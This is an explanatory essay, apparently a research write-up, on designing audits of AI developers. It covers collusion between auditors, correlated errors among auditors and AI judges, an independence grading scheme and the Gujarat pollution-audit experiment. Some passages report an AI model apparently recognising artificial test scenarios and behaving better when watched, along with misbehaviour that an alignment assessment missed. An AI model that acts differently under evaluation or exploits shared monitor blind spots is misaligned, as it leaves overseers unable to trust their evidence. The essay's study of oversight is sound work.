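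A harsher penalty on the manager can make collusion harder to prevent. A manager who stands to lose 10 from an honest report will pay up to 10 to prevent it. If the law adds a fine of 5, the manager will pay up to 15, and the shareholders have to spend more to keep the auditor honest. For this reason, Kofman and Lawarree find that the harshest possible penalty is not the best one. They also find that auditors are useful only if the manager's liability is high and the auditors' information is good, so abolishing the fine would not solve the problem. A law that raises fines on AI developers without raising the penalty for a false audit would make an auditor willing to collude more valuable to them.

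This result depends on an outside auditor who never colludes. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) study a principal who cannot commit in advance to carrying out audits. They show that if the auditor's independence is fairly easy to compromise, the auditor can be completely useless to this principal, even with very stiff penalties for fraud. This is a reason to use independent outside auditors, if the principal can find them.

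### Two auditors who would both take a bribe

Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, drop the assumption that the outside auditor is honest and treat both auditors as self-interested. They have the two auditors watch each other, which avoids the apparent need for a third auditor to watch the second, a fourth to watch the third, and so on.

Both auditors examine the agent at the same time, and each learns the truth and holds proof of it. The agent gains π if both hide the truth, so it offers each a bribe B to hide it. The auditors then report separately to the principal. If their reports disagree, the auditor who told the truth can prove it and earns a reward R, while the liar suffers a penalty P. If both tell the truth, each gets only the normal wage.

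The table gives the first auditor's payoff, then the second's. The numbers in brackets are for a gain of 10, which the agent splits into two bribes of 5, and a reward and penalty of 6 each.

| | Second auditor tells the truth | Second auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor tells the truth | 0, 0 | R, B − P (6, −1) |
| First auditor lies | B − P, R (−1, 6) | B, B (5, 5) |

If the second auditor tells the truth, the first loses 1 by lying (a bribe of 5 minus a penalty of 6) and gets 0 by telling the truth. If the second auditor lies, the first gets 5 by lying too and a reward of 6 by telling the truth. The second auditor faces the same choice, so each does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. Both would be better off if both lied, but neither can trust the other to do it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the textbook case in which two suspects each do best by confessing.

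Splitting the money differently doesn't help the agent. An auditor who expects the other to lie still needs a bribe of at least 6 to turn down the reward, and two such bribes would cost 12, more than the 10 the agent stands to gain. In general, the scheme works if the reward and the penalty are each larger than half the agent's gain. Kofman and Lawarree also keep the reward no larger than the whole gain, because otherwise the agent and an auditor might arrange to collect it and share the profit.

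Because both auditors tell the truth, the principal never pays the reward or imposes the penalty. The scheme's cost is the second auditor's wage, which Kofman and Lawarree think is the main reason the arrangement isn't more common. A tax authority, for example, would have to double its staff of inspectors.

### Sending the second auditor only sometimes

Sending the second auditor only some of the time saves money, but Kofman and Lawarree found that in some cases no penalty is then heavy enough to stop the first from colluding.

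In this version, the principal sends one auditor first. If that auditor reports nothing wrong, the principal sends a second with probability γ. Suppose the agent's gain is again 10, γ is 0.5, and the reward for exposing a liar is 9.

Suppose first that the principal never tells the auditors whether they are first or second. There is one second visit for every two first visits, so an auditor has a one in three chance of being second. An auditor who expects the other to take bribes earns the reward of 9 for refusing only when second, since a first auditor has nobody to expose. Refusing is therefore worth 9 ÷ 3 = 3 on average, and any bribe above 3 is enough. The agent pays 1.5 bribes on average and can afford up to 10 ÷ 1.5, or about 6.7, for each, so a bribe of 5 benefits the agent and both auditors but not the principal.

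The penalty does not appear in this calculation because two auditors who both take bribes never expose each other. If each is confident that the other will take a bribe, no penalty will deter them, however large. To break the deal, the principal would need to offer a reward above π/γ, which here is 20, twice the agent's gain.

An honest outcome is also possible in this game. If each auditor expects the other to refuse, a large penalty makes it sensible to refuse as well. But the dishonest outcome pays the auditors and the agent more, so Kofman and Lawarree expect them to settle on it.

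Now suppose the principal always tells the auditors their position. The second auditor knows that the first must have lied, since otherwise there would have been no second visit. The second auditor can collect 9 by exposing the lie, so the agent has to pay at least 9 for silence, which it can afford out of its gain of 10. The first auditor can predict this bribe, so they don't expect to be exposed and will accept even a tiny bribe themselves. The size of the penalty again makes no difference.

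The solution is for the principal to tell the second auditor only with probability ξ, without the agent or the first auditor knowing whether it has. An informed second auditor will insist on at least 9 to stay silent. The agent can't distinguish informed auditors from uninformed ones, so it would have to pay every auditor 9 to buy off an informed one. With one first visit and an average of half a second visit, that would cost 13.5. The agent has to offer less and accept that an informed auditor will expose the lie, so the first auditor now risks the penalty.

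With ξ at 0.5 and a penalty of 22, the calculation runs as follows:

- The agent loses the gain if an informed second auditor arrives, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The expected gain is therefore 7.5. The agent expects to pay 1.25 bribes, one to the first auditor and one to an uninformed second auditor a quarter of the time. The most the agent can offer is 7.5 ÷ 1.25 = 6.
- An auditor who hears nothing about position has a 20% chance of being second, so refusing is worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Accepting carries a 20% chance of being first and having an informed auditor follow, so the expected penalty is 0.2 × 22 = 4.4. The auditor needs a bribe of at least 1.8 + 4.4 = 6.2.

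The auditor wants 6.2 and the agent can pay only 6, so they can't agree.

The agent could also offer two different bribes, which would reveal to each auditor whether they came first. The second auditor would want 9, but the agent would be tempted to offer them the smaller bribe, as if they were first. The bribes credibly signal each auditor's position only if the first bribe is at least 8. The expected cost is then at least 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 12.5, which is again more than the gain.

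The published conditions give the same answer. To rule out different bribes, the reward R must exceed π/(1 + γ − ξγ), which is 8. To rule out equal bribes, R must exceed both π/(1 + γ), which is about 6.7, and [π − (π + P)γξ]/[γ(1 − ξ)], which is 8. A reward of 9 meets all three conditions.

But saving money on the second auditor requires a much larger penalty. When both auditors always reported, any penalty above 5 was enough. Here, with the reward at 9, it has to exceed 21. If the principal sent the second auditor only one time in ten, still informing half of them, and raised the reward to 9.6, the penalty would have to exceed about 180. Random second audits therefore save money only if the principal can threaten a very severe penalty. Kofman and Lawarree are thinking of penalties such as disgrace and prison, since most auditors couldn't pay fines that large.

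Mishra (2000), in *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement*, is more optimistic about using one corrupt official to watch another. Suppose an officer catches someone breaking a rule. The fine is 10, and the officer gets a reward of 8 for reporting it, so any bribe between 8 and 10 suits them both. Then suppose a second officer has a 50% chance of discovering the bribe. Being reported would bring the first officer a penalty of 10, but the second officer is also corrupt and accepts a bribe of 5 to stay quiet. Taking the original bribe therefore costs the first officer 2.5 on average, so the first officer would need at least 10.5, and the offender would rather pay the fine of 10.

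The difference is who pays for the second official's silence. In Mishra's example the first officer pays, which makes taking the original bribe less attractive. In Kofman and Lawarree's model the agent pays both auditors, and the first keeps the whole bribe. AI audits look more like the second case, because the developer would have the most to lose from exposure and the most money to prevent it.

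### Two regulators who see different evidence

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, study regulators who may each find different evidence. They show that dividing the work among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture, because each has less power to do the company a favour. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, gives a version simple enough to work through with numbers.

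Suppose a company gains 10 by hiding its true costs. The government has two methods of finding proof, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Both succeed 25% of the time, exactly one succeeds 50%, and neither succeeds 25%. A single regulator who uses both methods therefore finds proof in 75% of cases. In each of those cases, the government must pay the regulator 10 to match the company's bribe, so the average cost is 7.5.

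If the government instead gives each method to a different regulator, a regulator who finds proof doesn't know whether the other has found it too. Half the time the other has, and then the company won't pay for silence, because the truth will come out anyway. So hiding the proof is worth only 5 on average, and an average reward of 5 is enough to prevent it. Each regulator finds proof half the time, so rewarding both costs the government 5 on average instead of 7.5.

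The saving depends on neither regulator knowing what the other has found. If they compare findings before they deal with the company, they know when both have proof and can sell their silence together for 10. The government then has to pay them a total of 10 in those cases as well, and the average cost goes back to 7.5.

Laffont adds that for a given chance of finding the truth, the gain from splitting the work rises as the two regulators' findings become more alike. If they always find the same things, neither can hide anything from the government, and the rewards can fall to zero. But the second regulator then discovers nothing that the first would have missed, so auditors who are very good at preventing each other from colluding may be poor at catching each other's mistakes.

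Laffont's analysis also shows that splitting the regulator in two saves more money where side deals are easy, but separation is also harder to achieve there because the two regulators are more likely to collude with each other. He had developing countries in mind, but a small professional field where everybody knows everybody could have the same problem.

### Auditors who don't look

Kofman and Lawarree assume that auditing takes no effort, but a real auditor may take no bribe and still sign a report without checking anything. This can happen in Mishra's model, where officers earn extra only when they catch somebody, so they would stop looking if everyone obeyed the rules.

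*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes testing the auditor in secret. An earlier draft of the paper gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. A bonus for finding a mismatch would lead Bob to invent one, and a flat wage would let him skip the count. Ann therefore sometimes takes money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

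If Ann takes money on only one night in ten, Bob could report a match every night and be right 90% of the time. Rahman's more general contract prevents this by paying more for the rarer answer. Suppose counting costs Bob effort worth 1, and Ann pays him about 1.11 for correctly reporting a match and 10 for correctly reporting a mismatch. Always answering "match" earns him an average of 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1, and always answering "mismatch" earns him 0.1 × 10, which is also 1. Counting earns him an average of 2, or 1 after subtracting his effort. He therefore gains nothing by guessing, and raising both payments would make counting the better choice.

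Officials test American airport baggage inspectors in a similar way, by projecting images of bombs onto their screens and trying to smuggle weapons past them. In an AI audit, a regulator could switch off one of the developer's filters, or substitute a copy of the model with a known dangerous behaviour, and see whether the auditor noticed.

Someone at the developer would probably have to help prepare a secret test, and could warn the auditor. Rahman concedes that the contract is not robust to this kind of collusion, because if the worker under inspection tells the monitor what the owner secretly arranged, neither has to make any effort. Secret tests can deal with a lazy auditor, but rewards and penalties are still needed to deal with a corrupt one.

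### Do AI audits meet the conditions?

Outside auditors of AI companies usually know that they come second, as Anthropic's reviewers do. This resembles the case in which the principal always tells the auditors their position, where penalizing the first auditor cannot rule out collusion, however large the penalty. It would be safer for both auditors to examine the same control separately and submit their reports at the same time. The cost of two audits matters less here than it does for a tax authority, because developers release only a modest number of frontier models a year. A shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger obstacle.

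The two auditors must also be unable to coordinate. Kofman and Lawarree think this assumption is reasonable when the principal can draw on a very large pool of auditors, as a government might. AI evaluation is a much smaller field, so auditors are likely to know each other. An outside auditor also needs the internal team's help to find and understand the right records, so banning all contact would damage the audit. A principal could allow written factual questions but forbid the auditors to share their conclusions until both have reported.

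Repetition makes collusion even easier. In the worked example, an auditor earned 6 by exposing the other and 5 by staying silent. If both auditors expect to examine many more releases from the same developer, each can earn 5 on every release by staying silent, whereas exposing the other earns 6 only once and ends the arrangement. Kofman and Lawarree acknowledge that collusion is more likely in a repeated game. Randomly replacing one of the auditors before each release would help if there were enough auditors to choose from.

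The most doubtful assumption is that a lie leaves hard evidence. Kofman and Lawarree's auditors learn the truth without error, and the honest one can prove it. But two honest people can disagree about whether a model is close to automating AI research. If the principal punished whichever auditor seemed to be wrong, each auditor would try to guess the other's report, and a reward for exposing danger would tempt some to exaggerate it. Kofman and Lawarree rule out exaggeration by assuming that an auditor can't alter the evidence without the agent's help.

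The scheme is therefore better suited to facts that logs can prove, such as whether the developer ran a test, whether staff deleted a bad result, or whether a filter was on when the model went into use. An auditor who reports falsely about these facts deserves a penalty. Rewards and penalties of this kind are a poor way to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The sums could also be very large. If a delay would cost a developer $1 billion, each auditor's reward and penalty would have to exceed $500 million under Kofman and Lawarree's rule. A bribe of that size would be very hard to hide, and if secrecy reduced its value to a tenth, $50 million would be enough. Few AI evaluators could pay even that, so the penalty would probably have to include the loss of a licence or criminal charges, which only a public authority can impose.

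Kofman and Lawarree offer an answer to developers who say their secrets are too sensitive for outsiders. They note that American law largely prevents the tax authority from showing tax returns to people outside the Treasury, and suggest that two inside auditors could check each other instead. An AI company could likewise appoint two separate internal teams, but both would work for the same employer, whose managers would influence their careers.

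### Whose interests does the scheme protect?

In all these models, the principal wants the truth. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, shareholders want to know what their manager is hiding because the manager gains at their expense. An AI company's board is in the same position when managers hide something that could hurt the company, such as a security weakness that competitors could exploit. Two auditors who report separately to the board would protect it well against that.

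The board's incentives are different when the company profits and outsiders bear the harm. Suppose a release would earn a company 10 and cause expected harm of 54, of which the company would bear 4 and the public 50. Even if two honest auditors report all of this to the board, a board that looks only at the company's finances will approve the release, because the company comes out 6 ahead. The auditors have kept the managers from deceiving the board but have not protected the public.

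A board like this may also prefer not to find out whether a model is dangerous. If proof of a danger would force it to delay a release, it has a reason not to pay for that proof. Rahman similarly argues that an owner who monitored a worker personally would never verify the worker's effort, because the owner would then have to pay the worker. In Laffont's model, a political majority that shares in the regulated firm's gains is likewise less willing to pay for a second regulator than a majority that does not.

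The public benefits only if the principal takes harm to outsiders into account. That principal could be a public agency, or possibly a financially disinterested body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The whole company, including its board, then becomes the agent. The principal must also actually control both auditors' rewards and penalties, which is difficult when the developer pays the internal auditor's salary. The FAA, a public agency, was formally the principal for Boeing's authorized representatives, but it lacked that control.

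## How much does a second auditor add if both miss the same faults?

An honest, hardworking auditor can still pass a dangerous model by mistake. A second auditor helps only by noticing some of what the first overlooked, so it adds less when their misses are correlated, meaning that the two tend to overlook the same faults. Rewards and penalties can't fix these shared misses, because neither auditor knows there is anything to report.

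Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of the serious faults in a model. If their misses are unrelated, the second auditor also misses 20% of the faults that got past the first, so only 4% escape both. If they always miss the same faults, 20% escape and the second audit was a waste of money. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula for the cases in between. The auditors' chances of missing a fault are p_A and p_B, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses:

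Chance that both miss = p_A·p_B + ρ·√(p_A(1 − p_A)·p_B(1 − p_B))

Suppose each auditor misses 20% of faults, and the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5. The chance that both miss a fault is then 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, where 0.16 is √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8). Out of every 100 faults, the first auditor misses 20, and the second catches 8 of those, compared with 16 if their misses were independent.

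A less skilled second auditor can be the better choice if their misses are independent of the first auditor's. If the first auditor misses 20% of faults, adding a second who independently misses 30% leaves 6% undetected, while adding one who misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first auditor's, leaves 8%.

### Adding more auditors

A related formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the effective number of auditors, meaning how many independent auditors a group of n is equivalent to. It comes from survey research, where ten neighbours tell a pollster less than ten strangers would because their answers tend to be more alike. With ρ at 0.5, two auditors are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones and ten to 1.82, and the figure stays below two however many are added.

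The formula measures how much an average of the auditors' opinions can be trusted. It doesn't give the chance that they all miss a fault, which depends on why their misses are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander show this with auditors who each miss 10% of faults and whose misses have a correlation of about 0.44, so that 4.9% of faults escape any two of them. If the misses are correlated because some faults are invisible to everyone who uses a certain tool, 4.6% still escape nine auditors. If the reason is that faults range from easy to hard, only 0.9% do. Both cases give the same result for two auditors, so a regulator would have to try a third or fourth to find out whether it was worth paying for.

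### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers had already tested whether people who work separately make different mistakes. Some safety systems run several programs, written by different people for the same task, and follow the majority. This is very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 trial cases to be accepted.

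They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Of the students' programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about half the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The shared faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may simply be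 harder for everyone. They also warn that their result, which comes from one small program, may not apply to others.

AI programmers working on the same task also made some of the same mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested 48 programs written by AI systems from several companies. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical error, drawing the wrong kind of circle around three points.

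Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million cases. Much of the drop came from outvoting one very bad program, which had failed 10,469 times by itself. The worst group of three still failed 419 times. A second or third opinion protects well against one incompetent assessor, but much less against a mistake that competent assessors tend to make.

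### Nine AI judges, two opinions

Evaluators increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, because there are far too many answers for people to read. They often use several of these AI judges, hoping each will catch the others' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one that 100 people chose most often.

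The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong less than once. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. Panels of people seemed to be worth about twice as many independent votes, though this rough estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

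Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's test, the correlation was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found a larger gap, 0.53 against 0.34, but all the configurations together were still worth only 2.6 votes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that errors were more alike when models shared a developer, but also when models were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

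Newer models fit this pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right 91–93% of the time on a standard test of judging, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best models without the others scored 93.3%. A more varied panel is therefore useful, unless it lets weak judges outvote strong ones.

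An audit can let any judge raise an alarm for a person to investigate, instead of taking a majority vote. A weak judge that makes different mistakes from the others can then catch an extra fault without cancelling what they catch. These experiments also used short questions with known answers, so the judges' errors could be more or less correlated in a full safety audit. Nobody has measured that correlation well.

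### Why two AI auditors might miss the same fault

Internal and outside auditors often use the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, so both will miss any danger the tests don't cover. Both will also miss a danger if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better than usual. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's conclusions about Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model could probably recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios, which would weaken the evidence from them. A second auditor who ran more scenarios of the same kind would be falsely reassured in the same way.

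Internal and outside auditors may also get their evidence from the same source. For that review, Anthropic gave METR its full report, a draft by its internal reviewers and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR the access it used for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Outside auditors get very different amounts of access, but even an excellent auditor who relies on a developer's logs will miss an incident the logs leave out. Reading the internal reviewers' draft first may also steer an outside auditor towards the questions those reviewers had already asked.

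METR had its own evidence, including measurements of how long a task the model could complete. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, so the faults that the two missed overlapped, but not completely.

Auditors who trained together or read the same papers may also misread a problem in the same way. Anthropic has acknowledged that blind spots can develop because so much alignment testing happens inside companies and is published late or not at all. Hiring outside auditors should help with habits peculiar to one company, but it will help less with ideas the whole field shares. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes even though they were at universities on opposite sides of the country.

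Finally, the auditor's tools may resemble the model under audit. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade some of its tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. An older model grading its successor could likewise miss faults they share.

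A regulator could measure the overlap by planting faults, as in Rahman's secret tests of lazy auditors. Without known faults, it can't count what both auditors missed. Suppose it plants 50 faults and each auditor misses 10. By chance, we would expect both to miss about 2 of the same faults. If they miss 6 of the same faults, the correlation is 0.5, and if they miss the same 10, the second auditor catches nothing the first missed. Fifty faults would give only a rough estimate, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

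### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. They designed the scheme for audits of AI agents, systems that use tools and act with little supervision.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology does it share with the audited system? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The audited system, which wrote its own account |
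| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider, which controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud service | The provider, but only by faking records before an outside witness logs them |
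| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who can break the secure hardware that produced the records |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that one weakness is enough to ruin an audit, because a captured auditor will sign anything, an auditor using the same model as the audited system will miss what that model misses, and false records can support any conclusion. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 3 for control, but the audit would get 0 overall if the auditor used the audited system's model and relied on that system's account of itself.

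The paper illustrates the scheme with an imaginary company whose AI agent checks invoices. The internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. In this example, the audit would find and report only 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed and that leave a trace in those logs. This figure is calculated from assumptions, not measured. One assumption is that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, which leaves the second agent a 9.9% chance of catching a fault the first one missed. The other is that the team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. Other plausible assumptions give anything from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out faults the human auditors might find themselves.

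The model suggests that money may be better spent on an internal team with different technology and the most secure records than on an outside firm that uses the audited system's model family. The internal team would catch and report 51.6% of the hardest class of faults, while the outside firm would manage 8.9%, even with better records. But this assumes that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. If pressure from managers cut that to 10%, the internal team would do slightly worse than the outside firm. The 60% figure could be optimistic for a company whose managers badly want a release.

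The lowest-grade rule can also rank a better audit below a worse one. That internal team gets an overall grade of 1, but in the model it outperforms an audit graded 2 in every respect, which would catch 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another, and they want auditors to publish all three grades. The scheme is more useful for deciding what to ask about a proposed auditor than for setting a pass mark.

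### The cost of requiring two approvals

If both auditors must approve a model, either can block it by mistake. Suppose each wrongly blocks 5% of safe models, independently of the other. The probability that a safe model passes both is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so together they wrongly block 9.75% of safe models. If their wrongful blocks had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 7.4%.

The value of a second auditor depends on how many more dangerous models it stops and how many more safe ones it blocks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and each auditor passes 20% of the dangerous models and blocks 5% of the safe ones. One auditor alone would release 20 dangerous models and block 45 safe ones. A fully independent second auditor would stop 16 more dangerous models and block about 43 more safe ones, a ratio of 2.7 safe models blocked for each dangerous one stopped. If the two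 auditors' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the second would stop only 8 more dangerous models, and the ratio would double to 5.3. The ratio would also rise if dangerous models were rarer.

If both auditors missed exactly the same 20 dangerous models, the second would block 43 safe models. The public would face the same 20 dangerous models as before but lose the benefits of the 43 safe ones. The dangerous share of released models would rise slightly, from 2.3% to 2.4%, because fewer safe models would be released. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their model leaves out false alarms and so always favours more auditing.

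The harm from wrongly blocking a model depends on what happens next. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system around Gothenburg, Sweden, in which two programs calculated the signals separately and the lights turned red if their results differed. A false alarm delayed a train. For an AI model, a disagreement between auditors could likewise trigger a fixed period of further testing instead of a permanent refusal. A delay of a few weeks could still seriously harm a developer, but it would give the auditors time to find out which of them was wrong.

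## Do outside auditors report truthfully when the audited firm chooses and pays them?

An auditor who needs the audited firm's business next year has a reason to overlook faults deliberately. The firm can exploit this through auditor shopping, which means choosing an auditor, or threatening to change auditors, to get a favourable report. The best evidence on how much this distorts audits comes from other industries, especially an experiment with factories in India.

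### The Gujarat experiment

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India, sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to have a private audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and wastewater. The auditor sent the results to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

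The system had strong formal safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that prices suggested many audits were not genuine. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees (about $200–300). Plants that disclosed what they paid reported about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

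The researchers worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose about half of the plants at random for the new system, and left the rest to hire their own auditors as before. For the treated plants, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study.
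- They had engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that these backchecks might happen, but the colleges came unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

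The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the untreated plants, without warning the auditors or giving the board the results. These visits showed how truthful the auditors were under the old system.

Under the old system, auditors often reported falsely. For example, the legal limit for soot and dust in the gas from a plant's boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants in the control group were within the limit, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the backchecks, only 19% were in that band and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit.

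Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. The auditors probably wrote down numbers just below the limit because that was cheaper than measuring. Advance notice of audits wouldn't explain why so many readings fell just under the limit, though it may have led some plants to run their filters only on audit days. The treated plants also knew their audit dates.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. Auditors still weren't completely honest, as they put 39% of treated plants in the band just below the soot and dust limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

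The treated plants also polluted less than the untreated plants, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, a research network that took part in the study, reports this as a 28% cut in emissions in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* (2018). A few extremely dirty untreated plants account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

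Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. This is because honest reports changed what plants did mainly where the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened a plant with closure or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when the plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

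### The same auditors gave different reports

The new system attracting more honest auditors can't explain the result, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported differently under each. There were 9 such firms out of 42 in the first year and 15 out of 34 in the second. Within these firms, readings from plants under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than readings from plants under the old one, compared with a difference of 15 points across all auditors.

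The comparison also makes it unlikely that auditors became more honest just because they were earning more. Extra income would have improved their work at all their plants, but their work improved only where the new rules applied. In one version of the test, the researchers compared the same firms and also set each reading against its own backcheck. They found an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

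The same audit firms reported more truthfully about some plants than about others, so the main cause of the false reports was the terms on which the firms worked, rather than the dishonesty of a few of them. The board could not have removed that cause by certifying auditors more strictly. A regulator that accredits AI auditors for their skill and good character, but lets developers choose among them, would also leave it in place.

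### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because every treated plant got all of them. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each change separately and get useful results.

The changes probably work best together. A plant that can't choose its auditor can still bribe the one it gets, unless somebody checks the readings. Backchecks alone are weak if plants can keep rehiring lenient auditors. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements, even a randomly assigned auditor has a reason to skip them.

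The experiment offers some separate evidence on two of the changes, pay for accuracy and backchecks. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at treated plants and stayed flat at untreated ones. Under the new pay, an auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost 17,500 rupees per audit. But this pay began at all the treated plants at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise. After a recent backcheck, auditors also reported more accurately at untreated plants, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might visit those plants too.

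More frequent government inspections seem to have achieved less than better audits. The same team's longer report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results from a parallel test. Retired officials raised the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two a year to about four. The board cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be chance. The estimated effects of the two approaches are too imprecise to prove that better audits work better than more inspections.

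### What Gujarat did next

The board's leaders approved random assignment, backchecks and fixed fees in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, which took until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits a plant, and plants pay a fixed amount.

The board did not go on to adopt backchecks. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie thought the reason might be a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Backchecks need funding every year, while random assignment costs little once the software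 exists.

India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 of the scheme's reports from 2017 to 2019. The CAG's *Other important issues* (2022) describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from the board's own inspections and from monitors installed at the plants. These mismatches don't prove that anyone lied, because emissions change from day to day. A backcheck soon after each audit would have helped to show whether the auditors' readings were accurate. Without backchecks, the board has no good way to tell whether its auditors are still more truthful than they were before the reform. The CAG also found that the public couldn't see the audit reports, and that the state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018.

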